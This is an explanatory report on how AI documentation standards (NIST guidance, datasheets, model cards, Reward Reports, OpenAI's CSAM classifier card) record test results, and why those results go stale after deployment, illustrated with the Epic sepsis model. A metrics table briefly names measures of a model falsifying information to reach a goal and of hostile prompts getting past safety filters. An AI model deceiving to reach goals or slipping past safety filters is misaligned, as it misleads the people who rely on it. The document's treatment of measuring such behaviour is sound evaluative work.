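# How AI documentation standards record test results, and whether they require systems to be tested again after deployment

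## What is recorded about an AI system, and how a recorded result goes out of date

AI documentation standards are the laws, official guidelines and templates that set out what the makers and users of an AI system should record about it: its purpose, how it was tested, and how well it did. A hospital or a bank can use this record to decide whether to buy or keep using a system. Most test results in these records date from before release. Afterwards the developer updates the system, new people start using it, and the data it processes changes, so a figure that was correct on release day can mislead a reader two years later. Standards differ considerably in whether they require retesting.

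### The parts of a recorded result

Suppose a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) takes a chest X-ray and outputs "flag" or "clear" for tuberculosis. A clinic sends flagged patients for further tests and sends the rest home. Before release, the developer tests the classifier on X-rays from 1,000 patients at a chest clinic, 100 of whom have tuberculosis. It flags 90 of the 100 patients with the disease and clears 810 of the 900 without it.

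The developer wants to know how well the classifier tells ill people from healthy ones. Nobody can observe this property directly, so the developer uses two measures, which are defined ways of putting a number or grade on a property. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the classifier flags (90 of 100, or 90%), and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears (810 of 900, also 90%).

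Calculating either number requires labels. A label is the answer treated as correct for one example, in this case the result of growing bacteria from the patient's sputum in a laboratory. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, supplies much of the vocabulary in this field. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts an international definition of accuracy as closeness to the true values or "the values accepted as being true". The definition includes accepted values because labels can be wrong.

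Suppose two doctors supply the labels by looking at the X-rays instead. The usual check on their agreement is Cohen's kappa, (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each doctor calls 10% of the X-rays positive, they would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Actual agreement on 91% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.5.

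A good score is also not yet validation. Validation is evidence that a system does what its intended use requires, while verification is evidence that it meets its written specification. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) keeps the two apart, and adds that validation depends on knowing the use case, the context and the requirements of the organisation that will use the system. If the specification reads "at least 88% sensitivity on the clinic's X-rays", the classifier passes verification. Whether it suits a clinic with one laboratory technician, who must test 180 flagged people to find 90 ill ones, is a matter for validation, and the developer cannot settle it alone. (Even these terms are still somewhat fluid. In August 2026, in its notice for NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), the agency was asking for comments on how to define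 testing, evaluation, validation and verification.)

The result then goes into a document. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) uses the term "documentation artifact" for any record that describes all or part of a product or service. A model card is a short structured document on one model's intended use, test data, measures, results and limits. A system card is a longer report by a developer on a released AI system, including its safety tests and safeguards. A trust label is a public mark or grade for a whole product or organisation, and is unrelated to the labels on test examples.

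A reader learns very little from a bare "90%" in any of these. NIST advises always reporting accuracy figures with a clearly defined, realistic test set and details of the method. For the classifier, that would mean recording at least the version, the clinic, the month, the kind of label, and the score above which the software flags a patient.

### Some properties are easier to measure than others

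These records cover more than accuracy. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, lists seven trustworthiness characteristics, the properties people use to judge a system. The table gives an example measure for each, mostly from NIST's online catalogue.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Meets the needs of its intended use, and goes on doing so for a given time under given conditions | False positive and false negative rates |
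| Safe | Does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment | Share of interactions in which a model falsifies information to reach a goal |
| Secure and resilient | Withstands attacks and unexpected events, or degrades safely | Share of hostile prompts that get past a model's safety filters |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs | Agreement between the people who supply labels |
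| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means | Number of clauses in a decision rule |
| Privacy-enhanced | Protects anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal data | Share of test cases in which an attacker correctly infers identity or sensitive attributes |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Addresses harmful bias and discrimination | Gap between groups in the share who get a positive outcome |

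An error rate is easy to measure by counting how often the system's outputs differ from the labels. Two people who count the same cases will get the same number.

Explainability is much harder to measure because there is no agreement on what to count. Some of the catalogue's measures describe the model itself: rule length applies to rule-based models, and the number of coefficients applies to logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Neither works for a neural network that classifies X-rays. Other measures describe people, such as how long someone takes to predict what the system will do, or how satisfied users say they are with its explanations on a questionnaire. But users can be satisfied with a wrong explanation, and a satisfaction score can't be converted into a measure such as rule length.

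Explainability is also harder to measure repeatedly, because studies with human subjects need volunteers, and may need consent forms and ethical approval, each time. NIST tags every measure in the catalogue with the stages of a system's life at which it applies. It tags the main fairness measures "Operate & Monitor", but not rule length, response time or the satisfaction scale. This is consistent with NIST's long history of testing speech recognition, machine vision and biometrics, typically for performance. NIST describes standards for measuring other properties as "critically needed", but concedes that nobody can turn some objectives into testable criteria with enough rigour, so those objectives may never have such standards.

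### How a true result becomes untrue

A record that version 1 of a classifier flagged 90 of 100 ill patients from one clinic in March will always be true, but the broader claim readers want, that the classifier finds 90% of people who are ill, can go out of date. NIST describes evaluation results in general as "time-bound" and considers the problem particularly pronounced for AI, because changes in a system's surroundings can alter the statistics that a model relies on and because some systems keep learning in use.

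Drift is any change after release that can make an earlier test result untrue. The change may be in the data, in the relation between the data and the correct answers, or in the system's behaviour. The simplest kind is a change in the inputs. For example, a clinic buys a new X-ray machine, its images look different from those in the test, and the system's sensitivity falls even though the patients haven't changed.

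The share of positive cases can also change, which is easy to overlook because the classifier itself gets no worse. Suppose a health service moves the classifier from the chest clinic, where 10% of people have tuberculosis, to a van that screens the general public, of whom 2% have it. Sensitivity and specificity both stay at 90%.

| Per 1,000 people | Clinic (10% ill) | Van (2% ill) |
|---|---|---|
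| Ill and flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Ill and missed | 10 | 2 |
| Healthy but flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Healthy and cleared | 810 | 882 |
| All flagged | 180 | 116 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 16% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. With prevalence standing for the share of people who are ill, the formula is:

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

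For the van that is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. A doctor who learned at the clinic that half of all flags are real would now be wrong about five flags in six. Yet overall accuracy is 90% in both places. So whether the record is out of date depends on which number the developer put in it: the sensitivity and specificity still hold, and the predictive value is off by a factor of three. (Real life is less tidy. The van will probably meet people at an earlier stage of the disease, with fainter signs on the X-ray, and then sensitivity drops as well.)

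If the two columns are read as two groups of patients at one clinic, the same figures show why fairness is hard to record. The catalogue contains several competing definitions. Equalized odds requires the same rates of true and false positives in each group, and the classifier passes. Demographic parity requires the same share of positive outcomes, with a common threshold of 0.8 for the ratio between groups. The classifier fails because it flags 11.6% of the first group and 18% of the second, a ratio of 0.64. Calibration requires, roughly, that a flag mean the same thing for everyone. The classifier fails this badly, since 16% of flagged patients in the first group are ill, compared with 50% in the second. If the two groups had started with equal rates of illness that later diverged, the recorded results for demographic parity and calibration would have gone out of date, while the result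 for equalized odds would still hold.

A more fundamental kind of drift changes which answer is correct for a given input. For example, if another lung infection spreads and leaves shadows like those of tuberculosis, an X-ray that used to indicate tuberculosis will often indicate the other infection instead. Retraining on the old X-rays would not help, because their labels reflect the old relation between image and disease.

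People also change systems on purpose. The developer can release a new version of the model. The hospital can also keep the same model but lower the score at which its software flags a patient, which raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as only its architecture and parameters, so their template for models doesn't cover a setting like that.

Or the clinic may start using the classifier for another task, such as checking whether treated patients have recovered. This is a different problem from drift, because the 90% result was for diagnosis and nobody measured how well the classifier does the new task.

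Finally, a test can become unreliable. Language models learn from large amounts of text, and if a public test's questions leak into that text (contamination), a later model can score well by reproducing answers from its training data. The catalogue lists LiveBench, a test whose makers keep replacing the questions for this reason. This makes scores from different years harder to compare, because they are based on different questions.

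The X-ray classifier would have the same problem if a health ministry began counting anyone with a positive DNA test as a case, even when the laboratory culture stays negative. Some patients labelled "healthy" in the original test would then count as ill, and the old 90% would no longer apply under the ministry's definition. Definitions of the characteristics can also change. NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) after the White House, in a July 2025 plan, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

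### Monitoring and reassessment

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as any type of measurement after deployment, including tracking, data collection and information gathering. That is broad enough to cover a count of complaints or server failures. Reassessment is a narrower term that means measuring a trustworthiness characteristic again after deployment and comparing the result with the recorded one.

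In the van example, someone who monitors only the number of flags sees it fall from 180 per 1,000 people to 116. This monitoring takes little effort and is worth doing because it shows that something has changed, but the fall has at least two explanations that the count alone can't distinguish. Perhaps only 2% of people are now ill and the classifier works as before. Or perhaps 10% are still ill, but a new X-ray machine has cut the classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 26%. It would then make 26 correct flags and 90 false ones per 1,000 people, and send home 74 of every 100 people with tuberculosis.

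Only labels can tell these apart. Somebody has to run the laboratory test on a sample of people, including some whom the classifier cleared, and compute sensitivity again. (After release, labels often come late, cost a lot or never arrive, as Rao and colleagues report.)

A comparison with the old figure means little if the two teams tested in different ways. For language models, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Chance alone can also easily move a measured sensitivity of 90% by five or six points in either direction when the sample includes 100 ill patients.

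A trigger is the date, event or size of change at which a standard requires reassessment. Participants in the workshops behind the monitoring report wanted "deviation thresholds" of this kind, which would prompt a review once a system moved far enough from its baseline.

Four questions bring out what any given standard does about all this:

1. What must the developer record? Without the measure, the labels, the test population, the version and the date, nobody can repeat the test, and a new number has nothing to stand beside.
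2. What triggers a new measurement? A yearly check would catch the move to the van up to a year late. A rule tied to new versions of the model would never catch it, since the model stayed the same.
3. Who makes the measurement? The developer knows the model but, as NIST points out, is unlikely to know how customers use it. The customer knows the setting and lacks the technical insight.
4. Does the new result enter the record that readers see? A developer could measure again, find a sensitivity of 60%, and file the figure internally while the public model card still reads 90%. Where a document does include results from after release, Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that it clearly show when those parts were last updated.

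## Datasheets and model cards from 2018, and what published cards contain

Between March and October 2018, three groups of researchers proposed the datasheet, the FactSheet and the model card as standard documents for AI. All three groups had noticed that people who took over a dataset, model or online AI service from someone else had no standard place to look up what it was for or how well it worked. In all three proposals, the documentation is voluntary and the maker of the dataset, model or service writes it.

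### Three proposals for three kinds of product

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from electronics, where every capacitor comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Electronics needs these datasheets because a small oddity in one component can upset a whole circuit. Datasets have oddities too, which affect the models trained on them. The paper therefore provides some fifty questions for dataset creators. The questions roughly follow a dataset's life, covering why the creators made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what others should and shouldn't use it for, how they distribute it, and who maintains it.

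Gebru and colleagues spent about a year refining the questions, partly by trying them out on product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when they were grouped in one section, so the later version spreads them through the others. After lawyers commented, Gebru and colleagues also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. They want people to fill in the answers by hand, because the questions are partly meant to make creators think before they collect any data.

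The second proposal came from IBM. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, started from the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer gives written assurance that a product meets a standard. Such declarations are often voluntary, and the manufacturer runs the tests itself. (For some goods that isn't enough. US law lets makers of many consumer products declare their own compliance, but an approved laboratory must test children's products.)

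A FactSheet describes a whole AI service, because that is what customers deal with. A speech translation service, for example, may contain one model that recognises speech, another that translates the text and a third that produces the translated speech. Arnold and colleagues point out that a system built from safe parts can be unsafe, and vice versa. Separate documents on the three models could therefore miss a problem in the service as a whole.

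They acknowledged that self-testing lets suppliers choose flattering measures and test conditions. They proposed that the field define both so precisely that a customer could repeat the test, which might avoid what they called the "onerous requirement" of third-party testing. They also worried that compulsory outside checks could stifle a young industry if imposed before anyone knew which requirements mattered for safety.

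Model cards came last of the three and have become a standard tool. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model. They were mainly concerned that a good average can hide bad results for some people. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later research showed that such systems did worse on darker-skinned women. In this and other cases, people discovered the errors only after release.

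Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask developers to break results down by group and by combinations of groups. They illustrate the need for combinations with a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired women as secretaries and Black people in its factories, so judges saw no discrimination against either group. But all the secretaries were white and all the Black factory workers were men, which left no jobs for Black women. Separate figures for women and for Black people would not have shown this.

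### The nine sections, filled in for a smile detector

The paper includes a completed card for a model that detects whether a person in a photograph is smiling. The table lists the card's nine sections and what Mitchell and colleagues wrote in each.

| Section | What belongs in it | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a neural network first trained on face recognition |
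| Intended use | Intended tasks and users; uses to avoid | Adding cartoon smiles, describing photos to blind people, finding smiling photos; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and surroundings that may affect results, and which of them the card reports | Reports age and gender; names race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as possibly relevant |
| Metrics | Measures and reasons for choosing them, decision thresholds, method for estimating uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
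| Evaluation data | Test datasets, why the developer chose them, how it prepared them | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos, chosen as a proof of concept |
| Training data | The same details where possible, or at least the mix of groups | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
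| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps taken to reduce harm | The faces belong to public figures, and the developers inferred no new information about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps, further tests, the ideal test set | No data on race or skin type; only two genders; a better test set would record skin type, camera and lighting |

The four error rates measure different things. Two are calculated from people's actual expressions. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling people whom the model labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling people whom it labels as not smiling. The other two are calculated from the model's predictions. The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" predictions that are wrong (one minus the positive predictive value, which appears in the tuberculosis example), and the false omission rate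 is the share of "not smiling" predictions that are wrong.

For older men, the false discovery rate is much higher than for other groups. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that many "smiling" verdicts on older men are wrong, and suggest further training on pictures of them. There is another possible cause, though, and it is the one at work in the screening van. If older men simply smile less often in celebrity photos, their false discovery rate goes up even when the model has the same false positive and false negative rates for everyone. A reader can check this, because three of the rates together reveal how common smiling is in a group:

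smiling people ÷ unsmiling people = [false positive rate × (1 − false discovery rate)] ÷ [(1 − false negative rate) × false discovery rate]

With the clinic's figures from the tuberculosis example (10%, 10% and 50%), the formula gives 0.05 ÷ 0.45, or one ill person for every nine healthy ones, which matches the example. A card with only one of the rates would not allow this check. Mitchell and colleagues list all four rates because people disagree about which errors matter. For example, an operator of surveillance cameras wants few misses, while the people on camera want few false alarms.

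"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also suggests that digital cards include a slider showing the results at different thresholds. This would be an easy way to keep a card from going out of date when a user changes the threshold. A hospital that lowers the score at which its software flags a patient could read the new error rates off the card, as long as its patients still resembled the ones in the test.

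### Where the labels are described

Annotators labelled smiles by physical appearance, so the card rules out using the model to detect emotion. A model that matched these labels perfectly would identify what annotators call a smile, including a polite smile from a miserable person.

The age and gender labels also come from annotators' impressions. Mistakes in these labels blur the differences between age and gender groups, which are the card's main results. For tests that involve identity, Mitchell and colleagues recommend using labels that people gave themselves or stating clearly that the labels are someone else's perception.

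None of the model card's nine sections is specifically about labels. Mitchell and colleagues want readers to know who annotated the data, what instructions and pay the annotators received, and how far they agreed with each other, but they leave this to the dataset's documentation, for which they cite datasheets among other formats. Datasheets cover part of it. Gebru and colleagues ask whether each example has a label, how the labelling was done, whether the raw data was kept, whether the labelling software is available to others, and whether there are known errors or "sources of noise". They also ask who collected the data and how they were paid. They do not ask how often the annotators agreed.

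A dataset's creator could report agreement between labellers when describing errors and noise, but nothing prompts them to. A developer could complete both documents in good faith without recording that the two doctors who labelled chest X-rays had a kappa of only 0.5, even though that figure strongly affects how much a reader should trust the classifier's 90%.

The second example card in the model card paper avoids the problem by using artificial test sentences. It describes a classifier from Perspective API, a service by Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is. Crowdworkers labelled the training comments, but Mitchell and colleagues made the test sentences by inserting words such as "gay" or "lesbian" into templates. Whoever writes a template knows whether it is toxic, so annotators would have little to disagree about. But according to the card's caveats, the sentences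 cover only a small set of very specific comments.

### Intervals around a result

Model cards are the most specific of the three proposals about uncertainty. Under the proposal, developers should explain how they estimated it and, where possible, give a confidence interval for each result. Mitchell and colleagues used bootstrap resampling for the smile detector. A computer draws photographs at random from the test set, putting each one back each time, until it has a new set of the same size. It calculates the error rate on that set and repeats the procedure many times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

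Confidence intervals matter more when a developer splits results by group, because each group has fewer people. In the tuberculosis test, the classifier correctly flagged 90 of 100 ill patients, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Suppose ten of those patients were women over seventy, and the classifier flagged nine of them. The rate is still 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 98%. On a card with dozens of subgroups this small, the differences between them would mostly be due to chance, and without intervals a reader could mistake them for real ones.

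Arnold and colleagues add that some suppliers estimate performance by setting aside one portion of the data for testing, while others rotate through several portions, and there is no standard for which to choose. A separate uncertainty is whether the training data resembles what the service will meet in use. Arnold and colleagues put this under safety, where they want suppliers to cover "robustness to dataset shift". An interval describes only how much a result would vary if the developer drew another test set from the same source, so it doesn't cover a change of source, such as when a clinic sends its classifier out in a van.

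### When the document should change

Datasheets include a group of questions on maintenance. Creators should state who maintains the dataset, how to contact them and whether there is a list of errors. They should also say whether they will update the dataset, for instance to correct labels, and if so how often, who will do it and how users will find out. They should explain what happens to older versions. An updated dataset should come with an updated datasheet.

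Gebru and colleagues concede that this works poorly for data that changes all the time. For a continuous stream, they suggest recording the number of examples per second instead of a total. The questions also cover only the dataset. If a hospital finds that 30 of the X-rays in a test set had the wrong label, its datasheet should list the correction, but there is no question about whether anyone tested the models again. A model card with a score based on the old labels could stay online unchanged.

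Model cards tie new test results to new releases. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of Perspective's toxicity classifier, whose card shows results for versions 1 and 5 side by side. The results use a variant of the area under the curve, which measures the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a harmless one. Version 1 did badly on sentences with "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", as some users had already noticed. The Perspective team then worked to reduce the bias, and version 5 has more even results across groups.

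This is a good model for how to compare an old result with a new one. The test sentences and the measure are the same for both versions, so the difference must come from the model. But a fixed test can only pick up changes in the model. If people invent new insults, or start using an old insult as a friendly word, the templates stay as they were and so does the score. The rules about new releases and updated datasets have the same limitation, and both would miss the move to the screening van. (Mitchell and colleagues do mention that practitioners could use cards to track a model's performance over time, without suggesting how often anyone should measure it.)

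Other researchers soon objected that many systems keep changing between releases. A video service may adjust its recommendations every day to keep people watching, and viewers' habits shift in response. Test results from before release describe a system and an audience that have since changed. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) deals with systems based on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts to a numerical reward. The paper divides every machine learning task into the data, the model and the quantity to optimise. Datasheets cover the data and model cards cover the model, so it proposes a Reward Report for the quantity to optimise.

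At that stage the idea was still a report that designers write in advance, so that the people affected could discuss what the system should optimise. Gilbert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a document that designers revise while the system is in use. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes the resulting six-section form. Designers state their motivations and what they expect the system to do, then keep assessing its performance after deployment. One section covers performance measures and ways the system might fail, and another covers the outside bodies the system will deal with and how it will stay accountable to them.

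The 2023 paper also recommends treating other AI systems this way if they take in data from their surroundings. The argument is plausible, because engineers often look at how a system behaves, change the objective and release it again, doing by hand what reinforcement learning does automatically.

Reward Reports come closer to reassessment than datasheets or model cards do, because designers write down what they expect and then check those expectations. But the designers do the assessing themselves, and no rule requires a developer to continue after the first version.

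### OpenAI's card for a child-abuse image classifier

Much longer and more candid cards now exist. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published one for an image classifier that estimates whether a picture is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The company offers the classifier free to organisations it has vetted. Online platforms can recognise known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, but they need a classifier for new images, which have no fingerprint on file. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), no developer had published a model card for such a classifier before. ROOST built the classifier into its free safety software at launch, so it isn't a disinterested observer.

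The training and test images come from past cases held by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives reports of such material. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the card defines the categories OpenAI used. They also report that its account of the classifier's limits includes problems of the wider field, such as the lack of common standards. (Margaret Mitchell, first author of the 2018 model card paper, is one of the five authors.)

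The origin of the data makes outside checks difficult. In 2018 Mitchell and colleagues wanted test sets that third parties could use. That isn't possible for abuse images, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. Customers therefore can't rerun OpenAI's test, however precisely the company describes it. ROOST reports that the card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and has started its own research into how accurate the available tools are.

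The card covers precision and recall in detail. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of abusive images that the classifier flags. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged images that are abusive. A platform can usually raise one only by lowering the other. With a low threshold, the classifier catches more abuse but also sends human reviewers more harmless family photos.

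OpenAI broke down the classifier's results by estimated age, race and sex. The result that attracted most attention was a difference in recall between racial groups. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even with only 50 images tagged as Black, random variation would move the figure by about 14 points either way, and the smallest gap is 23 points.

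Rodriguez and colleagues warn that, if the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They also consider US racial categories a poor basis for the comparison because the categories don't measure what people look like, so a reader can't tell from the race tags alone whether the classifier struggles with darker skin, with the kinds of photographs in those cases, or with something else. Reporting results by skin type, as Mitchell and colleagues recommended in 2018, would help separate the effect of darker skin from the other explanations. ROOST says that results are also weaker for the youngest children and that OpenAI has not yet tested the classifier on video.

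The section on evaluation in live use is the most relevant here because it shows how an accurate laboratory result can mislead. ROOST singles out the card's explanation of why precision on a reserved test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. The rarity of abusive content can have a large effect by itself, as rarity did in the screening van example. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. If half of the test images are abusive, 99.9% of its flags are right. On a platform where one upload in 10,000 is abusive, it correctly flags 90 out of a million uploads and wrongly flags about 1,000. Its precision there is 8%, so a safety team's staffing plan based on the test result would be badly wrong.

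OpenAI also tested the classifier on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) summarises the company's estimates that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be right (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9). This comparison helps OpenAI choose between the two tools, but it is less useful to a platform that has neither, because doubling a precision of 4% leads to a very different workload from doubling one of 40%.

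Three early partners ran tests of their own, and their figures look comparable until one asks what each of them counted:

| Partner | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision, at a strict threshold |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company decided to ban someone |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases with sexualised drawings or animations of children | Recall, for one type of material |

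The 25% at invideo AI doesn't mean that three quarters of the flags were wrong, because a company might remove an image without banning the user, or pass a case on without reaching a decision. SafetyKit's 90% doesn't measure how many harmless drawings the classifier also flagged.

All these results predate the general release, since OpenAI published the card on the same day as the classifier. The company measured on live data, which many developers don't do, but it has not yet had occasion to measure again and compare the results. None of the card's 22 section headings refers to updates, maintenance or retesting. Rodriguez and colleagues expect OpenAI to investigate the racial gap and "demonstrate improvement", which would require a second measurement on comparable images, published where readers of the first can find it.

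### How complete most cards are, and the case for short ones

OpenAI's card is far from typical. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024), the largest audit of ordinary cards, analysed 32,111 of them on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and most often left the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact empty. Many cards therefore describe how a model was built but contain no test results that could go out of date.

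These counts are dated because they come from a snapshot of the site in autumn 2022, when it held about 75,000 models, and most of the models people use today came later. A count of filled sections also can't show whether the figures were correct or whether the developer ever revised them. A card with a full evaluation section from 2021 counts as complete, even if the model has since had three new versions.

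*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations keep any training dataset without a datasheet out of their internal registries. Engineers who need a dataset would then have to get its datasheet written first, even though datasheets are otherwise optional. This check happens only once, when the dataset enters the registry.

People who defend short, voluntary cards argue that a modest document that developers write and users read is more useful than a thorough one that neither group bothers with. Experience with datasheets gives this some support. Gebru and colleagues found that creators would probably fill them in only if doing so fitted into their existing work, and that for some teams this meant recording less. Google, for example, released a lighter "data card" with one of its image datasets. Datasheets take time to write, and they can expose a company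 to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. Each additional question adds to the time and the risks.

Cards also seem to affect which models people choose. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none, and weekly downloads then rose moderately. This is decent evidence that a card helps attract users to a model, but weaker evidence that anyone reads the test results, since a tidy page with instructions and sample code may attract people just as well.

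In *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, an essay from earlier in 2026, Mitchell and four other researchers attribute the spread of model cards to competition. Hundreds of general-purpose models compete for developers, who need reliable information to choose between similar ones, so openness became an advantage. The researchers also argue that customers benefit from knowing a model's weaknesses. A safety team that knows its classifier does badly on certain images can send those images to human reviewers instead of missing them.

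The same explanation applies where voluntary cards fail. Platforms that look for new abuse images have had only a few classifiers to choose from, and none of the makers published a card in the eight years after the model card paper. Each had reason to fear criticism or even lawsuits if it went first. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that OpenAI's competitors may have the same racial gap or a worse one, but nobody can tell because those companies publish nothing. ROOST has tried to put gentle pressure on makers by having its software display a model card for every outside tool that a platform connects. If the maker has provided no information, users see the empty fields.

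Competition also gives developers little reason to keep a card current. Good documentation helps a developer while customers are choosing a model. Once customers have built their products around it, testing it again costs the developer money, and a lower score gives customers a reason to leave. Rodriguez and colleagues cite research suggesting that transparency reduced racial bias in other areas of image recognition, so public results can push developers to improve their models and then test them again. But that pressure depends on someone outside the company paying attention, and few of the models on Hugging Face will get as much scrutiny as a child-safety tool from OpenAI.

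## Deployed systems whose recorded results did not hold, 2017 to 2025

Between 2017 and 2025, researchers repeatedly compared the recorded results of AI systems with new measurements, and the new ones were often worse. Some recorded results had never applied to the place where people used the system. In other cases, conditions had changed since the test, or the developer had changed the model. Readers can tell from a test's date how long conditions have had to change, but a hospital can't tell from it whether its patients differ from those in the test.

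### The Epic sepsis model in new hospitals

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software to detect it. One of the most common tools is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals. The model gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic's information sheet reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC here is the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

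In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's records. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from NHLBI, a US research institute that supported the work. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%), even though it sent alerts for 18% of all stays. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUC of 0.63. Only 12% of patients with an alert went on to have sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case.

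Epic and the Michigan researchers labeled sepsis cases differently. Epic counted every case that a hospital had billed as sepsis, although hospitals differ in how they bill. It also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and they left out scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients or hospitals.

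The timing of predictions matters because the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. Its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis, which would improve the test result without helping the doctor. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults that examined this problem. The model appeared accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, but by then staff already suspected it.

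Epic disputed the 2021 findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. The objection is reasonable for the missed cases and false alarms, which depend on the threshold. But a different threshold would not have changed the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Only refitting the model to local patients could have raised the AUC.

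The Michigan test alone can't show how much of the gap came from the hospital, the labels or the passage of time. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, so the data were several years old by 2018. Later tests point strongly to differences between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both the original model and its 2022 replacement on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems.

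| Version | Tested by | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | Michigan researchers, on stays in 2018–2019 | 0.63 |
| 1 | Researchers at four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Epic, at three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Researchers at the same four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.82–0.92 |

In the third row, every health system tested the same version with the same definition of sepsis over about a year and a half, so the model's age can't explain why one got 0.65 and another 0.84. An earlier comparison of nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 encounters from 2020 to 2022, suggests a reason. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. It did especially badly in two county emergency departments, where *External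 validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes.

Epic's figures for version 2 held up well after each health system refitted the model to its own past patients, which gives some support to Epic's argument about tuning. But the researchers collected their data right after installation and only from refitted models, so their results can't show how version 2 performs over time or without refitting.

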